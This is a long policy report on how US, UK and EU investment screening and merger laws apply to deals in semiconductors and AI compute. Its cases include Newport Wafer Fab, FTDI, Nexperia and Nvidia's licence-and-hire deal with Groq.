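The proposal would also tighten the rules on hardware. It would prohibit investment in high-bandwidth memory, in the optical components that connect chips in data centres, and in the development of chips made from the family of materials that includes indium phosphide. Americans could therefore not invest in Chinese companies that do much the same work as HieFo's factory. They would have to notify the Treasury of investments in networking for high-performance computing and in the production of any chips the bans do not cover.

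Covered companies would include any whose management a Chinese person can direct through shares, a contract or other means. The Treasury would also look at where a company does most of its business, not just where it has its headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks this is a response to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by the American venture capital firm Benchmark.

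The proposed ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The compute thresholds still apply until a new rule takes effect.

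### Foreign acquisitions and start-up funding

Congress has strengthened CFIUS twice in the past 20 years. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 put the committee's process into law and directed it to consider critical infrastructure and technology. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended its authority to some minority stakes and made certain filings mandatory.

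Godsell, Lel and Miller (2023) studied the earlier reform in *U.S. National Security and De-globalization*. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares two groups before and after a change:

Effect = (change in affected industries) − (change in other industries)

Foreign takeovers fell in industries that the reform made more sensitive, relative to other industries. This is better evidence of the reform's effect than an overall fall in foreign takeovers, because a worldwide slump should affect both groups. But the financial crisis began at almost the same time as the reform. If the crisis reduced foreign takeovers more in the sensitive industries, part of the measured effect came from the crisis.

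The fall in Chinese investment around the 2018 reform is even harder to interpret. By Rhodium Group's count, Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018. Most of that drop came before the new law took effect. The Lattice decision may have discouraged some buyers, but Beijing had also begun to restrict large foreign purchases by Chinese companies in late 2016.

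The closest evidence on start-ups concerns what foreign investors learn, not how much funding CFIUS drives away. *Fencing Off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined investments by foreign companies in American start-ups from 1976 to 2015 and found signs that knowledge flowed back to the investors. In the paper's model, foreign money lets some American founders pursue technologies they could not otherwise afford, but the knowledge that leaks out can still justify the government making such investments more expensive.

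This gives some support to screening foreign stakes in chip start-ups, but it doesn't show how strict the screening should be. The study covers companies in general, and only the period before the 2018 reform, so it can't show how many AI or chip start-ups have gone without funding since then.

### American buyers

CFIUS has clearly affected the nationality of owners. None of the five buyers now owns the business it wanted, and Chinese investors know that an American chip company of any size is a risky target. Its effect on concentration has been mostly accidental. Blocking Broadcom kept Qualcomm independent, which supporters of dispersal would welcome, but Fairchild's fear of CFIUS helped a domestic competitor buy it.

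The day before Semtech announced its purchase of HieFo, Nvidia said it had invested $4 billion in Coherent and Lumentum, two American makers of optical components, according to Asianet Newsable's *Semtech Acquires HieFo For $34 Million After Nvidia's Photonics Investments* (2026). That was more than 100 times what Semtech paid. The investment tied the leading AI chip company more closely to two suppliers that its rivals might also need, but CFIUS could not review it because Nvidia is American.

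## What British and European investment screening has done in chips and AI

Unlike CFIUS, British ministers can act against domestic buyers. In the year to March 2026, they issued nine "final orders" under the NSIA, which block a deal, unwind it or set conditions on it. Five of the orders involved buyers linked to Britain and three involved buyers linked to China, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the government's latest figures.

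### The British caseload

The government received a record 1,324 notifications that year, up from 1,143, and 1,135 of them were mandatory. It called in 60 deals for a full assessment. Companies had notified 54 of these, and officials found the other six by monitoring the market, according to Bristows' *NSIA Report No 5* (2026). Ministers cleared 44 deals after a full assessment, and companies withdrew four. Ministers issued nine final orders, down from 17 the year before, and only one of them blocked a deal.

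About 14 of the 44 cleared deals had Chinese links. So even when officials were worried enough about a Chinese investment to call it in, it usually went ahead. As with CFIUS, the figures leave out investors whom the law deterred.

Travers Smith's breakdown lists five of the nine orders under advanced materials, three under data infrastructure, and none under AI or computing hardware. The breakdown understates the number of chip cases because the British rules put much semiconductor work under advanced materials. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), which officials keep up to date, includes several recent orders involving three companies whose work is close to computing, though none makes AI accelerators: Agile Analog, which designs analogue circuits for other companies' chips; Paragraf, which makes graphene electronics;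 and Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company that the American firm IonQ bought.

In the AI sector, a filing is mandatory only if the target researches, develops or produces AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A company that trains a general-purpose language model does not automatically meet this test, though ministers can still call in a deal for it. The computing hardware sector covers processor designs, instruction sets, the low-level code that controls processors, and some of their security features. The advanced materials sector covers the design and manufacture of various semiconductors, and the data infrastructure sector mostly covers facilities that serve public bodies.

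In July 2025, the UK government proposed giving semiconductors their own sector. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the planned changes would also narrow mandatory filing for AI and widen it for data centres. The changes were still proposals in July 2026. The data-centre change would make the law more relevant to AI compute, since a large commercial data centre can matter to national security even if no public body uses it.

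### Newport Wafer Fab

On 5 July 2021, Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, bought the 86 per cent of Newport Wafer Fab that it did not already own. The price was about £63 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK blocks Chinese-led buyout of Newport Wafer Fab over national security concerns* (2022). The factory, in South Wales, was Britain's largest chip factory and supplied chips for cars and industrial equipment. It used 200-millimetre wafers, while the most advanced factories use 300-millimetre ones.

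The NSIA was not yet in force when Nexperia bought the factory, but it lets ministers review deals completed since 12 November 2020. In April 2022, members of the US Congress urged their president to press Britain to intervene, as Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition* recounts. Ministers called in the purchase the next month. In November, 16 months after the purchase, the business secretary, Grant Shapps, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory.

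The UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) cites two future risks as its reasons. The factory might go back to working with compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and have military uses, and this could undermine British capabilities. Nexperia might also gain access to the expertise of neighbouring chip companies, and its links with those companies might keep them out of national security projects.

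Vishay, an American chipmaker, agreed in November 2023 to buy the factory for $177 million (about £140 million) in cash. That was nearly double the £73 million at which Nexperia's own purchase had valued the whole business, though Nexperia had owned and run the factory in the meantime. Nexperia (2023) still called the order "unjust" and said it would continue to challenge it.

Ministers approved the sale to Vishay in 2024 on the sole condition that Vishay tell the government before completing any agreement that lets another company use part of the site (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc*, 2024). Vishay (2024) said the purchase would speed up its plans to make chips from silicon carbide, a compound semiconductor. The work that ministers did not want under Chinese ownership may therefore go ahead under American ownership, which was the purpose of the order. But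 the sale was completed 32 months after Nexperia's purchase, and Nexperia could have learned a good deal about the factory in that time.

### A licence, design software and optical chips

The first deal that ministers blocked under the NSIA, in July 2022, was a technology licence rather than a company takeover. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could then have developed, made and sold products based on them. These sensors put a small processor beside each pixel, so a camera can analyse an image without first sending it to a separate chip. This is useful for drones and robots that need to react quickly.

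A month later, they blocked the sale of Pulsic, a small Bristol company that makes chip design software, to a Hong Kong company called Super Orange. Taipei Times (2022) traced Super Orange to a Chinese design software firm whose second-largest owner was the "Big Fund", China's $50 billion state fund for semiconductors. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) cites the risk that Pulsic's software could help build advanced chips for military use. It also cites the risk that someone could alter the software to add features to a chip without the user's knowledge.

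In December 2022, British ministers stopped the sale of HiLight Research, a Southampton company that designs chips for fibre-optic links, to SiLight, a Shanghai company. The UK government's *Acquisition of HiLight Research limited by SiLight (Shanghai) Semiconductors Limited* (2022) explains the decision in a single sentence about technology that could be used to build capabilities that may threaten British security. HiLight's products, like HieFo's laser chips, are useful in AI data centres, so this case concerns compute more directly than the Newport case does.

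### FTDI and the courts

FTDI designs chips that connect devices by USB. It is registered in Glasgow, its managers work in Singapore, and outside foundries make its chips. On 7 December 2021, four weeks before the NSIA took effect, its owners sold an 80.2 per cent stake to funds run by JAC Capital, a Chinese state-backed firm that had earlier bought NXP's radio-frequency chip business. The reported price was $414 million.

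The High Court's judgment in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how officials handled the case. In 2022, they began looking into a possible purchase of FTDI by a different Chinese company. A caseworker checked the public company register and saw that FTDI had gained a new majority owner in December 2021. When the proposed purchase fell through, officials closed the case. The director of the screening unit learned of JAC Capital's purchase in May 2023, and the minister, Oliver Dowden, called it in that November. On the government's account of the dates, Dowden used the full six months the law allows.

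In November 2024, Pat McFadden, who had taken over the role, ordered JAC Capital's holding company to sell its entire stake in FTDI. The order cited the risks that British chip technology would go to China and that the owner could disrupt critical national infrastructure that used FTDI's products. However, officials had told McFadden that an order to deal with the technology risk would be neither necessary nor proportionate. They recommended a forced sale only because of the infrastructure risk, and the Treasury disagreed with that recommendation.

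The holding company replied that FTDI had very few British customers, could not manipulate its chips after selling them, and faced competitors with similar products. It challenged the order, which two judges upheld in July 2025. They heard some of the evidence in secret, with security-cleared lawyers called special advocates arguing for the holding company. The judges accepted that conditions on how FTDI was run would have reduced the risk, but they gave great weight to the minister's view that only a sale would reduce it enough.

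The judges did agree with the owner about the order's stated reasons, which they called "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive". The NSIA requires a final order to state reasons, and this one had not done so properly. The order still stood because McFadden had adequate reasons, even though it did not set them out. The notices about Pulsic, HiLight and Newport are similarly brief, which limits what anyone can learn from them. The FTDI notice gave equal space to a risk that officials thought did not justify an order.

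Ministers approved a buyer, Willow Vision, in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) sets conditions on payments, on communications between the parties and on FTDI's activities. The sale closed on 12 August, more than four and a half years after JAC Capital's purchase. The price was $250 million plus a possible further payment, according to TMTPost's *电连技术：参与投资项目股权处置达成协议，已收首期款* (2026). Without the further payment, that is about 40 per cent less than JAC Capital reportedly paid.

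Investors have to bear such losses themselves. In November 2025, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim for full compensation after the forced sale of a broadband company, as CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* explains. An investor who saw a one in ten chance of losing 40 per cent in this way would reasonably offer about 4 per cent less for a British chip company.

### The EU's old and new rules

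The EU's 2019 regulation let the Commission comment on foreign investments but did not require member states to screen them. When the regulation entered into force, 14 member states had no screening system, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. A Chinese investor that Germany turned away could buy a similar company in one of those countries without review.

The revised regulation closes most of this gap. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), but applies only from 17 January 2028. Every country must then screen sectors that include AI, semiconductors, military and dual-use items, and critical infrastructure, according to Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* (2026). Governments must also be able to call in deals that nobody notified, for at least 15 months after completion,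 according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026).

The new rules also cover purchases by companies based in the EU but controlled from outside it. Chinese investors have often invested in European chip companies through European subsidiaries. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that the old regulation did not apply to a Hungarian buyer with a foreign parent, which left governments unsure when they could stop such deals.

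The Commission will see fewer routine cases because the new rules limit notifications to high-risk deals, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026). National governments keep the final decision and rarely block deals. In 2023, they blocked about 1 per cent of the investments they formally decided on and set conditions on about 10 per cent, according to the Commission's annual screening report.

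### Elmos and Siltronic

Elmos, a German maker of car chips, agreed in 2021 to sell its Dortmund factory for €85 million to Silex, a Swedish company owned by the Chinese company Sai MicroElectronics. The German cabinet blocked the sale in November 2022, a week before the Newport order, as Silicon UK's *UK Government Blocks Newport Wafer Fab Acquisition, Citing National Security* reports. The factory's technology was decades behind the leading edge, and Elmos had planned to buy more of its wafers from outside foundries.

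The American company Littelfuse later bought the Dortmund factory for about €93 million. In both Newport and Dortmund, an American company replaced a Chinese-owned buyer and paid more. Semtech did the same when it bought HieFo. Three cases are too few to show that sellers generally lose nothing from a refusal, and FTDI's owner lost a lot.

Siltronic mattered more to advanced chips. It is one of five companies that make most of the world's silicon wafers, the discs on which foundries and memory makers build their chips. GlobalWafers of Taiwan, another of the five, offered €4.35 billion for it. The German economy ministry had not approved the deal by the deadline of 31 January 2022, so the offer lapsed. The ministry said it had not had enough time to study the conditions that Chinese competition officials had attached to their approval ten days earlier.

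Germany therefore stopped a €4.35 billion deal without deciding that it threatened security. The deal's failure also kept the number of large wafer makers at five, which supporters of dispersal would welcome. GlobalWafers put the money into expansion instead and announced a new factory in Texas that June. By 2025, Siltronic's shares were trading at less than half of the €145 that GlobalWafers had offered.

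### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The most drastic European action against a Chinese-owned chipmaker relied on the Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 rather than a screening law. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the act, which no minister had used before, to take powers over Nexperia. He could block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe. Production could continue, and Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, kept formal ownership.

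Dutch screening law could not have done this, because it covers only acquisitions since September 2020 and Wingtech had gained control of Nexperia in 2019. The law took effect in June 2023. JAC Capital and Wise Road, the firm that later tried to buy Magnachip, had bought Nexperia from NXP in 2017 for $2.75 billion. The law did apply when Nexperia bought Nowi, a Dutch chip start-up, and ministers cleared that deal in 2023.

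Separately, some of Nexperia's European managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies. They accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of making Nexperia order far more wafers than it needed from another company he controlled. The court suspended Zhang on 1 October and soon gave an independent administrator control of almost all Nexperia's shares. The court acted under company law, so it did not need to find a threat to national security.

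China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of the resulting chips to China for packaging, so the ban cut off much of its supply. The chips cost only cents each, but cars contain hundreds of them. Honda stopped work at a Mexican factory and cut production in the United States and Canada.

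In late October, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the company's Chinese plant, whose managers had begun to reject its instructions. China started to allow some exports in November, and Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, but the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended.

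The Netherlands partly succeeded in keeping Nexperia's European factories out of Zhang's control, but its use of a law meant to secure the supply of goods led to a shortage. Blocking Nexperia's sale in 2017 or 2019 would have been much less disruptive, since the owner would not yet have controlled the business. The dispute also shows that control over ownership gives a government little say over factories in another country.

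### Few cases at the frontier of AI

Graphcore is the clearest case of European screening applied to a designer of AI accelerators. The Bristol company once hoped to compete with Nvidia, and investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020. SoftBank bought it in 2024 for a much lower, undisclosed price. Sifted reported that Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, told reporters the government had approved the deal after a national security review and the CMA had also cleared it. SoftBank already controlled Arm, so the deal put two of Britain's most important chip designers under one Japanese owner. British AI hardware might have fared worse without the sale, because Graphcore was short of money and customers.

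Most of the other businesses made older or simpler products. Newport, Elmos and Nexperia mainly made chips for cars and industry, while Pulsic and HiLight were small suppliers in fields that also matter for AI. Nvidia's bid for Arm would have been a much bigger test of investment screening, but it collapsed first.

One reason for this pattern is that Europe has few companies at the frontier of AI compute, and foreign buyers have not tried to take over the most important one, ASML. Another is that Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, eight years before the NSIA gave ministers a general power to screen such deals. DeepMind is now central to Google's AI work.

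### How screening affects investment

European studies find that screening discourages some foreign buyers, but none of the main studies looks at chips or AI separately. *Mild Deglobalization* (Eichenauer and Wang, 2024) compared sectors that governments had begun to screen with sectors they had not, using acquisitions across high-income countries from 2007 to 2022. The number of foreign acquisitions in screened sectors fell by between a tenth and a sixth relative to the others. The study measured only the number of deals, so it can't show whether the missing ones would have been dangerous.

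Screening can also lower the value of companies that nobody is trying to buy. In May 2014, during General Electric's bid for the energy business of Alstom, the French government suddenly extended its veto over foreign takeovers to several more industries. *Does Protectionist Anti-takeover Legislation Lead to Managerial Entrenchment?* (Frattaroli, 2020) found that the affected companies' share prices fell, apparently because shareholders had less hope of a high offer. It found little sign that managers ran their companies worse once foreign bidders were less of a threat.

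In *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, Dinç and Erel (2013) studied large merger attempts in the EU from 1997 to 2006. They found that when a government resisted a foreign bid, foreign companies became less likely to bid for other companies in that country. Much of this resistance was informal and had little to do with security. Modern screening laws give investors clearer rules, which may reduce this deterrent effect, but a one-sentence notice like HiLight's gives them little guidance on how to avoid a refusal.

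## Which AI deals the laws cover and which they miss

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay at least $17 billion to license the technology of Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired Groq's founder and president. Nvidia did not file the deal for American merger review. Whether an authority can review such an arrangement depends on how its law defines a deal, and these definitions vary widely.

### What counts as a deal

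American merger law applies when one company acquires another's shares or assets. If the deal's value is above a threshold set each year, the parties must file before completing it, but some exceptions matter in AI. An investor that buys up to 10 per cent of a company and takes no part in running it doesn't have to file. A buyer of non-voting shares doesn't have to file either, and an investor holding a loan that can convert into voting shares doesn't have to file until it converts the loan. The FTC's filing office has long treated an exclusive licence as an asset, because the owner gives up the right to use the technology. It doesn't treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset, and hiring someone is not an acquisition.

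The EU can review a deal if it gives the buyer control, meaning lasting "decisive influence" over the company. A majority of the shares normally gives control, and a smaller stake can too if it comes with a veto over the budget or senior appointments.

Britain's CMA can act at a lower level, when a buyer gains "material influence" over a company's commercial policy. A 25 per cent stake is usually enough, since it lets the holder block some shareholder resolutions, and the CMA may examine stakes of 15 per cent or less. The next two levels are de facto control and then a controlling interest, and each move up counts as a new deal.

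CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business, whatever the price. If the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes that bring a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions. It could therefore review a Japanese fund's 3 per cent stake in an American chip designer if the stake came with an observer seat, but not an American fund's 49 per cent stake.

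### Four ways to gain compute or influence over it

A large technology company that wants more compute, or more influence over those who have it, could buy a minority stake in a chip designer or AI developer, sign a long-term supply contract, license a start-up's technology and hire its staff, or build its own data centres.

| | US merger control | EU merger control | UK merger control | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
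| Minority stake | Yes, if it carries votes; small passive stakes need no filing | Only with decisive influence | Only with material influence | Foreign investors only, with control or certain access, board or decision rights |
| Cloud or chip supply contract | No | Almost never | Not alone, but it can add to material influence | No |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Yes for an exclusive licence; disputed for a non-exclusive one | Yes, if staff and technology together amount to a business | Yes, on the same condition | Foreign buyers only, if they gain control of an American business |
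| Own data centres | No | No | No | No, apart from some land near sensitive sites |

A "yes" in the EU or British column means only that the arrangement can count as a merger. The companies must also meet the turnover or share-of-supply tests, and many start-ups are too small to meet them.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers more kinds of deal than the country's merger law. Ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision sensors, although no company was being sold. In the United States, CFIUS can investigate a deal that was never filed with it, as it did with HieFo, but only if a foreign buyer is involved.

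Competition authorities can still challenge a supply contract under other laws, for example if it stops a customer from buying elsewhere. Such contracts can be worth far more than most mergers. In its accounts for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $119 billion of commitments for manufacturing, supplies and capacity, about seven times the price in the Groq deal.

### Nvidia and Groq

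Groq designed chips for inference, the work of running a trained model for its users. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, had helped create Google's TPU. Groq's chips hold a lot of data in fast on-chip memory and could run large language models at speeds that Nvidia's GPUs could not reach alone, according to ServerNews' *Минюст США проверит сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (2026). In September 2025, investors valued the company at $6.9 billion.

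On 24 December, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Ross would join Nvidia to develop the technology further, along with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep its cloud service running.

Early reports put the price of Nvidia's Groq deal at $20 billion. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia's annual filing listed $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests the higher figure may include the value of the hiring arrangement, but nobody has publicly reconciled the two figures.

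In the same filing, Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of what it bought as developed technology and $14.4 billion, about 85 per cent of the total, as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets, and under American accounting rules it arises only when a company acquires a business. This weakens Nvidia's claim that it bought a licence, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because competition law has its own definitions.

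Senators argued in two letters that Nvidia had effectively bought Groq. In the first, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published on 4 February, Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any such deals that broke the law. They listed earlier examples involving Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had said in January that the agency would look into such deals.

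Warren and Richard Blumenthal then sent Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a letter dated 19 March (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They asked why Nvidia had not simply bought Groq and what percentage of Groq's workforce it would hire. They wrote that other chipmakers could still license Groq's technology, but that it would be worth much less to them now that the engineers who improved it worked for Nvidia. They also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had been discussing the use of Groq's chips and that the talks ended after the deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy inference capacity from Nvidia.

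Nvidia said that it "did not acquire Groq, which continues to be a separate and independent business", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *Senators Probe NVIDIA's $20B Groq Deal for Antitrust Evasion* (2026). By then Nvidia had announced a processor that used Groq's technology.

In September, the New York Times reported that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The newspaper also reported that a fine was possible but that the department was unlikely to try to unwind the deal, according to Reuters' summary, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The department has been investigating Nvidia more broadly since 2024, and the questions about Groq became part of that wider investigation early in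 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*.

The department could argue that Nvidia should have filed the deal. A federal rule requires officials to disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing and to judge the substance of the transaction. But the maximum penalty is only about $53,000 a day. A full year's violation would cost Nvidia about $19 million, or 0.1 per cent of the $17 billion. A company that expected a long review or a refusal might prefer to pay the penalty.

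The department could also argue that the deal itself harmed competition, but this would be harder because Cerebras, SambaNova and d-Matrix still make competing inference chips. According to ServerNews, The Register wrote that even cancelling the deal would change little, because Groq would probably become another of Nvidia's hardware partners. A court could cancel the licence, but it could not order the engineers to return to Groq.

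According to the latest reports, from mid-September, the inquiry is open and may find no violation. Groq has been raising money to rebuild. Its August funding round, which Nvidia joined, valued it at $3.5 billion, about half its valuation before the deal.

### Poolside and Enfabrica

Nvidia had used the same structure in a smaller deal in September 2025, when it spent more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica and hire its chief executive. Enfabrica makes equipment that connects large numbers of AI chips.

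Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, followed in August 2026. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) gives the terms from a letter to Poolside's investors. Nvidia would pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside used to build its models, offer jobs to 109 of its staff and invest $1 billion in what remained of the company. The letter described the deal as "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire" (the industry's word for buying a company to get its staff).

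That description is more plausible for Poolside than it would be for Groq, because Poolside's three founders are staying. Poolside was also not a rival chip designer. The investment valued the company at $12 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's stake would be 1/13, about 7.7 per cent. A stake that small is exempt from filing if Nvidia is a purely passive investor, but Nvidia would be hard to call passive when it is also licensing the start-up's main technology and hiring its staff.

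### The British rulings on AI partnerships

The CMA has examined five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. It let all five through, for different legal reasons.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the most important case. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019. It could not review that change because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain at the time, according to WilmerHale's *AI and EU Merger Control*. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, and decided that it had not. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) notes that the CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's new investors and to a revised contract that let OpenAI get compute from other suppliers.

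A weakness in the British test is that a company can gain material influence over a start-up while the start-up has no British business, then greatly increase that influence without creating a new deal under the test, as long as the company stops short of control. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it would hold about 27 per cent of OpenAI. A stake of that size would normally show material influence, but Microsoft already had it.

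The CMA cleared Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral in May 2024. Microsoft had invested only €15 million for a stake of less than 1 per cent, and the CMA found that neither the investment nor the cloud contract gave Microsoft material influence over Mistral.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business, so the deal counted as a merger even though Microsoft had bought no shares. The CMA cleared the deal that September because Inflection's chatbot had few UK users and put little competitive pressure on Microsoft or anyone else.

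Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic passed later that month because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, the threshold at the time, and the companies did not meet the share-of-supply test. The CMA therefore did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had. In November, it found that Google, which held non-voting shares in Anthropic and supplied it with cloud services, had not gained material influence over the company.

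A new Amazon investment in Anthropic might well meet the size test today. Anthropic has grown enormously, and Amazon's share of the British cloud market may be large enough for the test added in January 2025. The CMA would still have to find that the investment gave Amazon material influence or a higher level of control.

Other authorities have mostly reached similar results. Vaithyanathan counts eight AI transactions that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside merger law. Brazil, however, ordered a review of the Inflection deal under its power to examine deals below its filing thresholds, because it considered the deal an ordinary acquisition in substance.

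### What the FTC found

The FTC studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It used its power to demand documents without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and published a staff report in January 2025.

Staff found that, besides shares, the contracts gave the investors various rights to revenue, consultation and exclusivity, and required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers. The investor gets most of its cash back as sales, keeps all its shares, and makes it harder for a rival cloud provider to win the developer's business.

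The report identified three risks. The partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it costly for the AI developers to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lack. In their February letter, the senators quoted the report's warning about "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms". The report did not find that any of the partnerships had broken the law.

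### Nvidia's stakes in customers and rivals

Nvidia now owns shares in many of the companies that buy its chips. Its stakes in private companies grew in value from $3.2 billion in April 2025 to $42.3 billion a year later, and it had committed to invest another $27 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports criticism of "circular" deals, in which Nvidia invests in customers such as OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of its partners' leases in exchange for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. American rules generally don't require a filing for a warrant until the holder uses it.

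In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy about 4 per cent of Intel, a rival and potential supplier, for $5 billion, and the FTC cleared the purchase in December. The law covered this minority stake because Nvidia was buying voting shares worth well over the threshold.

Economists have a way to estimate how much a stake in a rival matters. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, adapted the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If a company with market share a buys a fraction β of a rival with share b, and gains no say in how the rival is run, the adjusted index rises by:

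β × a × b

If a chip designer with 80 per cent of the market bought 10 per cent of a rival with a 5 per cent share, the deal would add 0.1 × 80 × 5 = 40 points. A full merger would add 800. Small passive stakes in small rivals are therefore a minor problem by this measure, but the measure leaves out any inside information the investor gets.

The formula does not apply to stakes in customers. When its chips are scarce, Nvidia might favour companies it partly owns, and a cloud provider in which it has no stake could wait longer for them. According to the senators' March letter, authorities have already investigated whether Nvidia favours such companies. The Justice Department's broader inquiry had not led to a case by September 2026.

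### The EU after Illumina

EU merger control can miss the purchase of a valuable start-up with little revenue because its filing thresholds depend on turnover. From 2021, the European Commission tried to close this gap by encouraging national authorities to refer small deals to it, including deals they had no power to review themselves.

The test case was Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina is an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in the EU. The Commission took the case at the request of France and other countries, and prohibited the deal in 2022. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction, because a national authority cannot refer a deal to the Commission if it could not review that deal under its own law.

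The ruling ended the Commission's review of Microsoft and Inflection. The Commission had decided that hiring Inflection's key staff and licensing its technology gave Microsoft lasting control of a business. But Inflection's turnover was too low for the Commission to review the deal without a referral, and the seven countries that had referred the case withdrew their requests.

WilmerHale describes other ways authorities can review such deals. Denmark, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden let their authorities call in some deals below the normal thresholds. Germany and Austria have thresholds based on the price of the deal, although Germany decided that Inflection had too few users there for its deal to qualify. A 2023 court ruling, Towercast, lets national authorities challenge a purchase that was not filed for review as an abuse of dominance, but only if the buyer is already dominant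 and the deal substantially impedes competition.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, the GPU software company, tested the call-in route. Run:ai was too small for a normal EU filing, so Italy called in the deal and referred it to the Commission. The Commission considered whether Nvidia might make its GPUs work badly with competing software. It cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024, finding that customers had credible alternatives to Run:ai.

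Nvidia sued the Commission for accepting the case even though the deal had already been approved, so the lawsuit was mainly about its future deals. Nvidia argued that letting a country call in a deal after the fact and then pass it to the Commission would bring back the uncertainty that the Illumina ruling had removed. An appeal on this question was still pending in July 2025, according to WilmerHale. If Nvidia wins, the review of small deals will depend largely on the national authorities that have the power and staff to do it alone.

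### Changing the rules

Lower filing thresholds would do little about licence-and-hire deals in the United States. Nvidia paid Groq more than 130 times the 2025 threshold but, because of the deal's form, did not file. In the EU, a threshold based on price would catch more start-up deals than one based on turnover. Germany's decision on Inflection suggests that lawmakers would also have to relax the local presence requirement. WilmerHale thinks that changing the EU's own thresholds in a reasonable time would be very difficult.

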